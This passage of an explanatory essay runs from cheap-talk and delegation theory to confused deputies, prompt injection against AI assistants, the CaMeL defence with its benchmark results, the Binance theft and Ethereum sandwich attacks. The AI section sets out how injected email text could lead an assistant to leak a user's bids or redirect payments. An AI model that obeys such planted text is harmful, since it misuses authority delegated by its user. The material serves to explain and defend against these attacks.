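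The right amount, θ, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If you choose *a*, your loss is (*a* − θ)² and the adviser's is (*a* − θ − *b*)², where *b* is his bias, here 0.1. You can't pay him to be honest. If you ignore him, your best choice is 1/2, and your average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

### Why free advice becomes vague

Advice is cheap talk if the adviser loses nothing by giving it and you can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such advice can convey. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor had committed himself to an investigation whose design the judge knew, but here neither you nor your partner can commit to anything.

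Exact figures fail at once. If you believed them, he would name a figure £10,000 too high. You would expect this and subtract £10,000, so he would add £20,000, and so on. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the adviser in effect tells you only which of a few intervals θ lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in part of the proof and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

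Take the case of two intervals. Your partner says "low" if θ is below a cutoff *c* and "high" if it is above. You respond with the midpoints, *c*/2 and (1 + *c*)/2. For him to switch messages at *c*, he must be indifferent there, so the amount he wants, *c* + *b*, must lie halfway between your two responses:

*c* + *b* = 1/4 + *c*/2, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. You spend £15,000 when he says "low" and £65,000 when he says "high". If the right amount is £29,000, he would like £39,000, which is slightly closer to £15,000 than to £65,000, so he says "low". He tells the truth because the messages are too vague to let him exaggerate by a little.

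Inside an interval of length *L* your average loss is *L*²/12, and θ falls there with probability *L*. Your overall average loss is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031.

The cutoff falls to zero when *b* reaches 1/4. Adding intervals doesn't help, because the same condition applies at every cutoff and makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it. Two intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 4*b* < 1, and three only if 12*b* < 1. So at *b* = 0.1 there can be at most two intervals. When *b* is 1/4 or more, your partner can say nothing credible, although you would both be better off if he could.

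Even a mildly biased adviser may tell you nothing. If you ignore him, he has no reason to say anything useful, and if he says nothing useful, you are right to ignore him. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it always exists. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) cites this as an argument for delegation, which has only one outcome. The figure of 0.031 assumes that you and the adviser have settled on the better equilibrium.

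A longer conversation helps slightly. In *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) describes a scheme by Krishna and Morgan for *b* = 0.1. Your partner first tells you whether the right amount is above £20,000. If it is, the two of you hold a lottery that neither can rig alone, for instance by naming numbers at the same moment and adding them. With probability 5/9, he then tells you whether the amount is above £40,000. If the lottery goes the other way, you spend £60,000. When the right amount is just under £20,000, he tells the truth because pretending it is higher would risk a shop far more expensive than even he wants. Your average loss falls from 0.031 to 0.030. At this level of bias, even a neutral mediator who passed on his messages could not improve on that.

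### Handing over the decision

If you let your partner spend whatever he likes, he overspends by £10,000 every time, and you lose *b*² = 0.01, less than a third of what you lose by listening to him. For any bias that allows exactly two intervals, the loss from advice is *b*² + 1/48, so full delegation is always better by 1/48. Delegation's relative advantage grows as the bias shrinks. At *b* = 0.01, the most informative advice has seven intervals and loses about 0.0033, while full delegation loses 0.0001. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that delegation beats communication more generally, unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the uncertainty of the principal (the person with the right to decide).

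Delegation works because you have given up the power to correct him, so he has no reason to hide what he knows. You can't get the same result by planning to listen to him and then do what he would have done, because once he has told you that he wants £50,000, you know that the right amount is £40,000 and will want to spend that instead. He foresees this and pads the figure. Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually makes you worse off unless the conflict is extreme, because an adviser who has to get a proposal past you will again shape it with your reaction in mind.

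You can still limit his choices in advance by forbidding him to spend more than a cap *k*. He hits the cap whenever θ is above *k* − *b*, and the average θ in those cases is halfway between *k* − *b* and 1. The best cap equals that average, because that is what you would choose if you knew only that he had hit the cap. Solving *k* = (*k* − *b* + 1)/2 gives *k* = 1 − *b*, or £90,000 for your partner. You lose *b*² when θ is below 1 − 2*b*. Above that, the error runs from *b* to −*b*, and your average loss over all states is *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

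According to Wolitzky, Holmström in 1977 and Melumad and Shibano in 1991 proved that a cap is the best fixed rule in this setting, and later work showed that random rules do no better. Kleiner writes in *Optimal delegation* that this theory has helped to explain managers' spending limits, regulators' price ceilings and maximum tariffs in trade agreements.

| Your average loss | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 0.5 |
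| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the adviser | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Listen to him | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Full delegation | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| Delegation with the best cap | 0.0087 | 0.054 | 0.083 |

The square roots of the losses in the first column give typical errors of about £29,000, £18,000, £10,000 and £9,300. So with a mildly biased adviser, most of the benefit comes from handing over the decision, and the cap adds little.

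In the middle column, where the bias is 0.3, you can't believe anything your partner tells you, and letting him decide freely is worse than ignoring him. But letting him choose any amount up to 0.7 cuts your loss by about a third compared with ignoring him. Even a ban on spending more than £100,000, which you would never want to do anyway, reduces the loss from full delegation from 0.090 to 0.072. So a partner whose advice is useless can still be worth trusting with a limited decision. This stops being true at *b* = 0.5, where the best cap is 1/2. Your partner always wants to spend at least that much, so he spends exactly what you would have spent without him.

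You can also give up part of your control without setting a cap. Dessein identified cases in which the principal does best to hand the decision to an intermediary. Suppose your partner's bias is 0.3 and you give the decision to a manager whose own bias is 0.15. Their biases are close enough that your partner can give the manager some credible advice. Your loss is 0.066, which is lower than if you ignored your partner but higher than if you capped him. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, studied a principal with two linked activities. Handing over control of one can improve what the adviser tells the principal about the other by enough to justify the loss of control if the activities are complementary, but it makes his advice worse if they are substitutes.

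Delegation's advantage over advice also depends on the principal having many possible actions. In *Accept or Reject*, an uninformed principal can only approve or reject a project. Informative advice and delegation then lead to the same outcome, because a recommendation to approve gives the principal all the information the adviser would have acted on.

### If you don't know the bias

You can set the cap at 1 − *b* only if you know *b*. If your partner's bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best single cap is 1 minus the square root of the average of *b*², or 0.78. Your average loss is then 0.033, compared with 0.031 if you knew his bias each time and set the cap to match. You could also offer a choice of terms and see which he picks, but *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that one cap for everybody is best if you dislike large errors strongly enough.

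A wrong guess about the bias doesn't add much to your loss either. If you set the cap for a bias of 0.1 and it is really 0.3, you lose 0.063 instead of 0.054. The opposite mistake raises your loss from 0.0087 to 0.015. Even with the wrong cap, both losses are well below 0.083.

This tolerance depends on knowing roughly which values of θ are likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and looks for the rule with the smallest loss in the worst state (a maximin standard). By that standard, a fixed cap is no better than full delegation, because any fixed set of permitted actions that leaves the adviser a real choice gives you a loss of at least *b*² in some state. If the limits are fixed, the best rule is therefore to let him decide when *b* is at most 1/2 and otherwise to choose 1/2 yourself.

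You can do better by drawing the limits at random. At *b* = 1/2, suppose you insist on 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise let him pick anything from 1/2 to 1. The first rule protects you when θ is low and the second when it is high, so your expected loss in the worst state falls from 1/4 to 3/16. The best rule always offers one default action, forbids everything just above it, and sometimes opens a higher range with random limits. The forbidden gap stops the adviser from choosing slightly higher actions when θ is low, because leaving the default requires a jump that he finds worthwhile only when θ is high enough.

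That rule lowers the worst expected loss to 0.166 at *b* = 1/2, but at *b* = 0.3 it lowers it only from 0.090 to 0.081, and at *b* = 0.1 the improvement is negligible. He and colleagues also show that if you know only an upper limit on the bias, you should design the rule for that limit. By their standard, the resulting rule is the best you can do even if the bias changes with θ in ways you can't predict.

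### Many decisions, and many advisers

When you deal with your partner repeatedly, you can limit his decisions as a group as well as individually. Say he sets the spending for ten shops at once and you fix the total at £500,000, the amount you expect ten shops to need. He would like to give each shop £10,000 more than it needs, but the fixed total prevents that. His best option is to give each shop what it needs, plus or minus the same sum for every shop, so that the spending adds up to £500,000.

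Your average loss per shop is then 1/(12*n*) for *n* shops, whatever his bias. With ten shops it is 0.0083, slightly less than the loss under the best cap at *b* = 0.1 and less than a sixth of the loss under the best cap at *b* = 0.3. With one shop it is 1/12, because fixing the total then means making the decision yourself.

Frankel (2014), in *Aligned Delegation*, found that budgets, quotas and rankings can give the best protection against the worst kind of adviser when you delegate many decisions and don't know his preferences. Under these rules, every type of adviser behaves as if he shared your aims. The shop budget has this property only because your partner's bias is the same for every shop. If he secretly favoured one, he could underfund the other nine to give it more. The budget also works only if he knows all ten amounts before he divides the money and you know what shops need on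 average.

Reputation is a less certain safeguard in a long relationship. *Sources of authority*, by Mailath and Postlewaite, defines a leader's authority as people following her cheap talk, and studies the tension between making good recommendations and making ones that people will follow. An adviser who wants you to keep listening may therefore hold back true advice that you would find hard to accept.

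In theory, adding a second adviser can make both completely honest if they both know θ. You ask them separately, and if their answers differ, you do something extreme that both would hate. Wolitzky points out that this arrangement isn't robust. If an adviser occasionally makes an honest mistake, you have to draw a sensible conclusion when they disagree, and Marco Battaglini showed that full honesty then breaks down in a one-dimensional problem when the biases are large enough.

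Battaglini's positive result applies to decisions with at least two dimensions. Suppose you have to settle both the budget and the opening date. One adviser wants to overspend but has no bias about the date, and another wants to open early but has no bias about money. You ask the first about the date and the second about the budget, and neither has anything to gain by lying. The same method works with any two biases that don't lie along one line, but every combination of answers must be possible. If a higher budget ruled out some dates, the first adviser could distort his advice about the date to make room for more spending. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi showed that for a large class of bounded problems, no robust arrangement gets the advisers to reveal everything.

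### An adviser who wants you to fail

So far your partner has wanted more spending than you do, but he has also wanted more when more is needed, and limited delegation depends on this. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) considers an agent whose preferences don't depend on the state at all. If you let him choose from an interval, he picks the same point every time, so you learn nothing from his expertise.

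If you and the adviser are in a zero-sum game, no cheap-talk equilibrium is better for you than babbling, and delegation is worse. If you let him choose any action from 0.4 to 0.6, he picks whichever end is further from θ, and your loss rises from 0.083 to 0.143. Any discretion harms you, so the best policy is to ignore his advice and delegate nothing.

A large bias is different from this kind of opposition, though the two are easy to confuse. In a single decision, a partner with *b* = 0.5 is no more useful to you than an enemy. But he would still divide a fixed budget among ten shops almost exactly as you would wish, while an enemy would put the money where it did the least good.

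### How people advise and delegate in the laboratory

In experiments, advisers reveal more than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang, in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2005), found that senders' messages were more informative, and receivers relied on them more, than in the most informative equilibrium. Lafky, Lai and Lim describe this as a consistent finding across experiments. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that both the extra information and the exaggeration persist when people write freely instead of choosing from a list of numbers. Free text made the outcomes more efficient, though senders gained more than receivers.

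Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, let managers choose between advice and limited delegation. A manager and a better-informed worker had to pick one of three projects. In three of the four possible states, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager earned 120 points from project A and 10 from project C, the worker earned 10 from A and 120 from C, and each earned 80 from project B. The probability that their interests agreed was 75, 60 or 40 per cent, depending on the group. The 466 participants played in two waves with slightly different rules.

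Workers almost always told the truth when their interests agreed with the manager's and almost never when they conflicted. Only 2 to 12 per cent of workers in a conflict admitted it or declined to give information. When managers let workers choose freely, the workers took project C in most conflicts, which left the manager worse off.

Managers who had to delegate limited the workers roughly as the theory recommends. They allowed an average of 2.6 projects when agreement was most likely, 1.9 in the middle group and 1.7 when it was least likely. But when managers could choose between listening and delegating, they kept the decision in 63 to 71 per cent of cases. When they could delegate only without limits, they kept it in 85 per cent of cases in the middle group and 94 per cent when agreement was least likely.

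This preference for keeping control was reasonable in the experiment. With only three projects, delegation has no clear theoretical advantage, and managers in the middle group earned significantly more by listening than by delegating. Their mistake was using the worker at all when conflict was likely. In the group with the least agreement, both listening and delegating earned managers less on average than always choosing project A would have.

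Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suspect that a few credulous managers keep advice informative. If some managers take messages at face value, even a calculating worker has a reason to speak plainly whenever the worker's and manager's interests agree. The evidence is indirect, because separate tests of workers' dislike of lying and managers' credulity poorly predicted how individuals behaved.

Honesty also depends on the setting. Brandts and Cooper (2025) studied a problem in which a manager and two agents had to coordinate while using the agents' private information. The three did better on average than by playing safe only when the manager had control and all three could talk freely. This arrangement worked because the agents then rarely lied.

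*Authority and communication in the laboratory* (Lai and Lim, 2012) reports the experiment closest to Dessein's comparison. Principals chose between full delegation and advice in two games. Where advice was the better option, principals almost always kept the decision and agents told the truth. In the other game, principals delegated in most cases, as the theory predicts, but many still kept the decision. Lai and Lim's explanation is that these principals expected some agents to be less calculating than the theory assumes and to tell them something useful.

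## Programs misled into misusing their authority: from a compiler to AI agents

A biased partner misuses the control you give him because he wants something you don't, but a computer program can misuse control without having goals of its own if someone other than its owner supplies part of its input. Programmers call such a program a confused deputy. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short account of an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy, who designed operating systems, calls the story nearly true because he changed some inessential details.

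### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into machine instructions, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its programmers made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, in the same directory as the compiler, SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

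SYSX also contained the billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open BILL for writing, and the operating system granted it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

The customer had no permission to write to BILL. The compiler put the output where the customer asked, as its programmers had intended, and the operating system applied its rule correctly. The customer influenced the compiler by choosing the file name, and so used control that Tymshare had delegated to the compiler.

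Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there, and the directory didn't have that name when programmers wrote this part of the compiler. It could refuse to write to BILL specifically, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

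The compiler's code for writing output was correct until somebody gave the compiler the licence. To foresee the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The operating system's rules were causing similar trouble. Each clause that let programs open a new kind of file made secure programs insecure, and each restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

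According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from two parties and could not keep the two authorities separate. The customer lent it the customer's own permissions to use for debugging output, and Tymshare gave it the licence to use for statistics. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name and did not indicate whose permission the compiler was using.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program specify which of its two authorities it was using. The compiler could then open the output file using only the customer's authority, and a request to write the output to BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority did not involve files.

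A narrower licence that let the compiler write to STAT and nothing else in SYSX would have protected BILL, but a customer could still have named STAT as the output file and wiped out the statistics. The compiler has to be able to write to STAT, so removing permissions it doesn't need can't protect that file.

### Names that carry their own permission

Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference to a resource that also carries permission to use it, much as a car key lets whoever holds it drive one particular car. With capabilities, the compiler starts with one for STAT, and a customer who wants debugging output hands over one for the file that should receive it. The compiler uses its own capability to write the statistics and the customer's to write the output, and never looks up a file by name. A customer who can't write to BILL or STAT has no capability for that file to hand over.

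Hardy and his colleagues had feared that capabilities would fill most of a computer's storage. He reports that capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms that the resulting systems were usually smaller than those based on access lists, which record who may use each file. But he gives no measurements, and he was senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was based on capabilities.

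According to Hardy, some systems added capabilities to their existing protections and ended up with more of the disadvantages of both approaches than the advantages. He concludes that capabilities have to be the foundation. That makes the remedy hard to adopt for anyone who already has a working system, which is probably one reason it did not replace the older designs.

A more technical objection concerns "rights amplification", in which two capabilities give more power together than separately. A contributor to *Confused Deputy*, a thread on a software developers' forum, mentions a case in which amplification may bring the problem back, depending on the exact rules. According to the thread, a program becomes a confused deputy when the user passes on something that doesn't carry full authority over the resource and the program's own permission silently supplies the rest. Amplification can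 meet both conditions if a user hands over a capability that gives no access by itself and the program combines it with one of its own. Designers can avoid this if they think to make the program's contribution explicit.

Anyone who holds a capability can use it, so capabilities don't protect against theft. They also don't help if the customer is allowed to write to a file and fills it with nonsense.

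### AI assistants that read other people's text

Suppose your bicycle firm uses an AI assistant that can read its email, open the shared folder and pay invoices. You gave the assistant this authority but, like the compiler, it acts on input that comes partly from others. It receives instructions from its developer, requests from you, and text from emails, documents and web pages. *Focus on Agents*, Google's guide to securing such systems, describes distinguishing your commands from untrusted information as a primary challenge.

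The underlying language model takes in all of this as text. Developers often use special markers to separate instructions from other material, but the markers don't guarantee that the model will treat an email's contents purely as information. Someone who emails you can therefore include text that the assistant acts on as though you had asked for it. This is called indirect prompt injection. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), researchers have found such text on publicly accessible web pages.

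An AI assistant is more vulnerable than the compiler in one respect, because an outsider who writes to it may be able to choose what it does as well as where its output goes. Tymshare's customer could choose where the compiler's output went but could not make the compiler do a new kind of thing.

Suppose the rival chain sends you an email of this kind, and the assistant reads it while summarising the morning's post. The text influences what the assistant does next. The assistant opens the folder containing your lease bids, using permission you delegated to it, and leaks the £40,000 figure by putting it in a message or document that the rival can see. The rival never had access to the folder, and the assistant might have taken any one of these actions on an ordinary day.

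You could have protected the bid by keeping the assistant away from strangers' email (blinding), denying it access to the bids (disempowerment), or stopping it from sending anything outside the firm (privacy). But you wanted an assistant mostly to read email, find documents and answer people.

The damage may also come long after the email. Google warns that an assistant may store planted text in its memory and act on it during an unrelated task, when you have no reason to connect the two. An adversary can also mislead the assistant about what information is appropriate to share, so that it discloses your health history while booking a restaurant.

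In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Raghavan and Schneier (2025) describe the general problem as making decisions from untrustworthy observations, and they call for systems that protect the integrity of input, processing and output. The problem also affects software other than language models. For example, an automated trading program that responds to other traders' orders can be baited with misleading ones.

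### Smaller permissions and more questions

Google recommends giving an agent only the tools and permissions its work requires, and adjusting them to each request. An assistant filling in a form, for example, would get only the information needed for that form. Like a cap on a biased partner's spending, this limits your loss even if you can't tell when something has gone wrong. As with the narrower licence at Tymshare, though, the program must keep the authority its job requires, so an assistant that pays invoices must still be able to make payments.

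Google's guide also recommends that users approve any action that changes their data or acts on their behalf. This works if the user reads the request and can see what is wrong with it. A shopkeeper who gets forty such requests a day will probably start approving them by habit, and a request to pay a familiar supplier looks the same whether or not somebody has changed the account number. Google also recommends logging what the assistant does, which helps people find the cause after something has gone wrong.

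### CaMeL: using suspect text in a compartment

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The design restricts what untrusted text can do, whether or not anyone recognises the text as an attack. It divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program that connects them.

Suppose you ask the agent to pay the tyre supplier's latest invoice. A planning model receives your request but none of your email. It writes a short program: find the supplier's latest message, extract the amount and the account number, and make the payment. A quarantined model then reads the message and fills in the two values. It has no tools, so it can't open a folder or send anything. If the message contains an instruction to look up your lease bids, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but the plan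 has no step for looking them up, and the planning model never receives the instruction.

This alone would not protect your money, because an outsider could still supply a false account number and send the payment to the wrong person without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each action, the connecting program checks the labels against a policy. If yours allowed payments only to accounts in the firm's own records, the program would stop a payment whose account number was labelled as coming from an email until you approved it.

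CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they differ from Hardy's. A capability in KeyKOS gives a program permission to use a resource, while a label in CaMeL restricts what the system may do with a piece of information. Both are meant to track whose authority lies behind an action.

The general in *Paranoia* who distrusts his spies stops reading their reports. CaMeL keeps suspect messages only from the planning model. The quarantined model still reads them, so you can get the amount on the invoice and lose much less information than if the whole system ignored the email. A commenter on *Diagonalization* made a similar proposal, to observe a powerful agent while keeping what you see out of your other decisions.

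Quarantine doesn't make the information true. If the supplier bills you £3,000 for £2,000 worth of tyres, the amount still has the right label and the money still goes to the right account. Catching the overcharge requires a different check, such as comparing the invoice with the order. Somebody also has to write the policies, and a policy strict enough to stop every theft will also stop some legitimate payments.

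### How much work still gets done

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some of the text contains injections. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with what its designers call provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes this drop as comparatively modest and CaMeL as substantially more secure than simpler defences, such as marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack, so practice should help an attacker less than it did against KataGo, whose defences failed once attackers had trained against them.

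Two injections were counted as successful in the original tests. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that in one case, the user had asked the assistant to make a payment by following the instructions in a document, which CaMeL's designers had excluded from the attacks they meant to stop. In the other, the assistant quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's automatic scoring wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack. Four independently built systems that track the flow of information leave much the same cases unsolved, and the paper treats this as a limit of the whole approach. That seems right for the payment, because if you tell an assistant to do whatever a document says, you have given the document's writer your authority, and no label can show which of the writer's instructions you would have wanted.

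The same paper reports new runs of CaMeL with a much larger loss of completed tasks than before. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, injections got through, including 138 of 141 in one category when CaMeL used the model MiMo-v2.5. Even the fixed plan gave no protection in two trials where the user asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to an available tool, so whoever wrote the file could again choose the actions. The paper also reports that another system, Randori, achieved nearly perfect security while completing about as many tasks as an undefended assistant.

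*ActGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tested CaMeL on a different benchmark, AgentDyn, with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives the results for CaMeL and two simpler defences: a tool filter, which removes tools the request doesn't seem to need, and ProtectAI, a detector that screens text for injections.

| Defence on AgentDyn | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Seconds per task |
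| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51% | 35% | 54 |
| Tool filter | 6% | 5% | 25 |
| ProtectAI | 1% | 1% | 101 |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 212 |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here, because the assistant completed no tasks and so had few chances to do harm. The other two defences did almost as badly, so assistants may be unusually hard to defend on this benchmark. The undefended assistant is also a poor choice, since it obeyed the attacker more often than it finished the user's work.

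CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026), which likewise proposes a competing defence, found that CaMeL took an average of 105 to 165 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model. AttriGuard's own method took 32 to 41 seconds, about three times as long as an undefended assistant. By those figures, CaMeL takes roughly ten times as long as an assistant with no defence.

People with a rival system to promote ran some of these tests, but the collapse in completed tasks appeared on more than one benchmark, so it's hard to dismiss. It probably has a lot to do with CaMeL's planning in advance. Paying an invoice always takes the same steps, but sorting out a customer's complaint may require reading one message to learn what to look for next. CaMeL's planning model can't read that message. Policies add to the loss if they block values that the task needs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, published in October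 2026, predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. For now, the seven-point loss in the original tests looks like a favourable case.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, probably the largest theft of cryptocurrency ever. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group. Cybernews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 billion attack* reports that North Korea has rejected the accusation, and that the hackers were still removing money nearly four hours after the first transfer. Other companies helped freeze close to $3 billion within a day, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses.

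The attack on Binance involved one of the company's own AI tools, so it may look like an example of a confused deputy. Binance published its initial findings on 3 November. Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (2026) summarises the early stages of the attack, and Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) follows it to the end.

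| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the attackers gained | Part played by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | An engineer on the wallet team clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software | The engineer's role and the names of colleagues | The engineer wanted to install an AI coding tool |
| September | A second engineer downloaded an "assignment" for a fake job interview to a company computer | Control of that computer | None established |
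| 20 October | The attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool | Control of two more engineers' computers | The tool helped in some way |
| 29 October | The attackers logged in with stolen credentials and reached the service that signs transactions | About $6.3 billion | None reported |

In the June episode, the malicious code was in the copy of Homebrew, not in the AI coding tool the engineer was looking for. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but it could not take back what the attackers had learned about the team. The headline on Landymore's article attributes this episode to employees' "vibe coding", meaning programming by telling an AI model what you want. Landymore wonders whether AI generated the personal photos and videos that the fake recruiters used to win the second engineer's trust, but the findings don't settle this.

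The attackers used the internal tool on 20 October, when they went from one compromised computer to three. Binance did not specify what the tool was or how they used it, according to HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* (the headline is in Australian dollars). The attackers may have fed the tool text that led it to misuse permissions the second engineer didn't have, which would make it a confused deputy. Or they may have posed as the engineer and used the tool with the engineer's own access. In that case the problem was the impersonation, because the tool did what the engineer was entitled to ask.

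Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling" fits either account. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that the company's response to the theft included rebuilding its internal AI tools and access controls. This suggests the tool had access to more than it should have, though a company might rebuild everything after such a loss anyway. It's also unclear whether the attackers needed the tool, since intruders who control one computer on a company's network often find other ways to reach the next.

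The rest of the route is better documented. One of the newly compromised computers held a token for deploying containers, which are self-contained software packages. The attackers used stolen credentials to deploy a container and run a script. Binance's preliminary findings indicate that they then gained access to the internal signing service, which could authorise transactions from the company's wallets. Through it they used an Ethereum blockchain feature that lets an account delegate some of its powers to a program without revealing the account's private key. The attackers used their own program, which gained partial control of a Binance wallet.

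The attackers learned who looked after the wallets, deceived an engineer, and then used control that belonged to Binance's staff and systems. Capabilities may not have stopped the last step, because the attackers had stolen a deployment token, which works for whoever holds it, much like a capability. A narrower token, or a rule that a second person must approve any new delegation from a wallet, might have helped more.

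In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, said the new element was the attackers' use of the victim's AI. He considers this the first large incident in which the question of such use appears in the public record. The other steps were a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and Segal said "none of it required a model". UNN's *Through a fake job interview* likewise reports that the hackers relied mainly on traditional deception.

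Binance had tried to limit what outsiders could learn about its staff. According to UNN, it forbids employees without public roles from keeping LinkedIn profiles, but the second engineer's profile on a job-hunting site mentioned working at Binance. A company spokesperson declined to say whether this broke the rule. Binance also said it had detected and prevented 57 attacks linked to North Korea in 2026, so most attempts evidently failed.

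Segal doubts that employees can learn to spot a fake interview, because real ones also ask candidates to download and run unfamiliar code. He recommends running such code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. Like CaMeL's quarantined model, a virtual machine limits what suspect material can reach while someone works with it. With one, the engineer could have completed the assignment without first deciding whether the recruiter was honest.

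Segal also gives a reason companies may hear about such attacks late. An employee who suspects an interview was a trap can't report it without admitting that they looked for another job on a company laptop. He has no information that this happened at Binance, but he advises companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward.

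## A trading bot that read others' orders and was then baited itself

The Binance thieves spent months deceiving people to find out who looked after the company's wallets, but anyone can see what strangers are about to buy on Ethereum, a blockchain on which people trade thousands of digital tokens. A trader normally broadcasts a signed order, which waits in a public queue called the mempool until it goes into a block, the batch of transactions that Ethereum adds to its ledger every twelve seconds. Specialist firms called builders assemble most blocks. They decide which orders go in and in what sequence, and they take payment for a good place. The validator, the participant whose turn it is to add a block, usually picks the block that pays most.

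Many orders go to automated exchanges, which are programs that each hold a pool of two assets, say ether (Ethereum's own currency) and dollars. Anyone can put in one asset and take out the other, as long as the product of the two reserves stays the same. If the pool holds *x* ether and *y* dollars and you add *v* dollars, you get *g* ether, where (*x* − *g*)(*y* + *v*) = *xy*.

### A sandwich, step by step

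Suppose the pool holds 1,000 ether and $2,000,000, so the product is 2 billion. A woman spends $100,000 on ether. The pool now has $2,100,000, so to keep the product the same it must hold 2,000,000,000/2,100,000 = 952.4 ether, and she gets the other 47.6. She pays an average of $2,100 per ether, although the opening price was $2,000, because her purchase drives the price up.

An attacker who reads her order in the queue can buy just before her and sell just after, which is called a sandwich attack. The table leaves out fees.

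| Step | Ether in the pool | Dollars in the pool | What the trader gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | |
| Attacker spends $100,000 | 952.4 | 2,100,000 | 47.6 ether |
| Victim spends $100,000 | 909.1 | 2,200,000 | 43.3 ether |
| Attacker sells his 47.6 ether | 956.7 | 2,090,498 | $109,502 |

She ends up with 4.3 ether less than she would have had, and he makes about $9,500. In effect, he has sold that ether to the pool at about $2,195 each. If the exchange charges a typical fee of 0.3 per cent a trade, his profit falls to about $8,900. He must also pay for his place in the block.

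He gains through information leakage, because he would have had nothing to trade around if he had not seen her order. He tells her nothing, and she had decided before he arrived. He can also predict the result exactly because the pool follows a published formula. This is an extreme case of the predictability that habryka warns about.

### What a price limit does

Orders normally state the least the buyer will accept, and the trade fails if the pool would pay her less. This limit bounds the attacker's profit however much money he has. By the end he has sold all the ether he bought, so the pool is short only of the amount *g* that the victim received. It holds 1,000 − *g* ether, and the constant product fixes how many dollars go with that. He has whatever is left of the pool's original $2,000,000 and her $100,000:

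profit = 2,100,000 − 2,000,000,000/(1,000 − *g*).

The less she gets, the more he makes, so he buys just enough to push her down to her limit.

| Her limit, relative to the 47.6 ether she expects | Least she accepts | Attacker's purchase | Attacker's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% below | 47.38 ether | $5,100 | $525 |
| 1% below | 47.14 ether | $10,300 | $1,050 |
| 5% below | 45.24 ether | $53,200 | $5,240 |
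| 9.1% below | 43.29 ether | $100,000 | $9,500 |

A tight limit can also make her order fail because of honest trades. With a 1 per cent limit, it fails if an honest buyer happens to spend more than $10,300 just ahead of her, and on a busy day she may have to try several times.

The limit works much like the cap on a biased partner's spending. She agrees to accept a price up to 5 per cent worse, and because the attacker can read that limit in her public order, he can make her price worse by the full 5 per cent.

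### How often it happens, and who keeps the money

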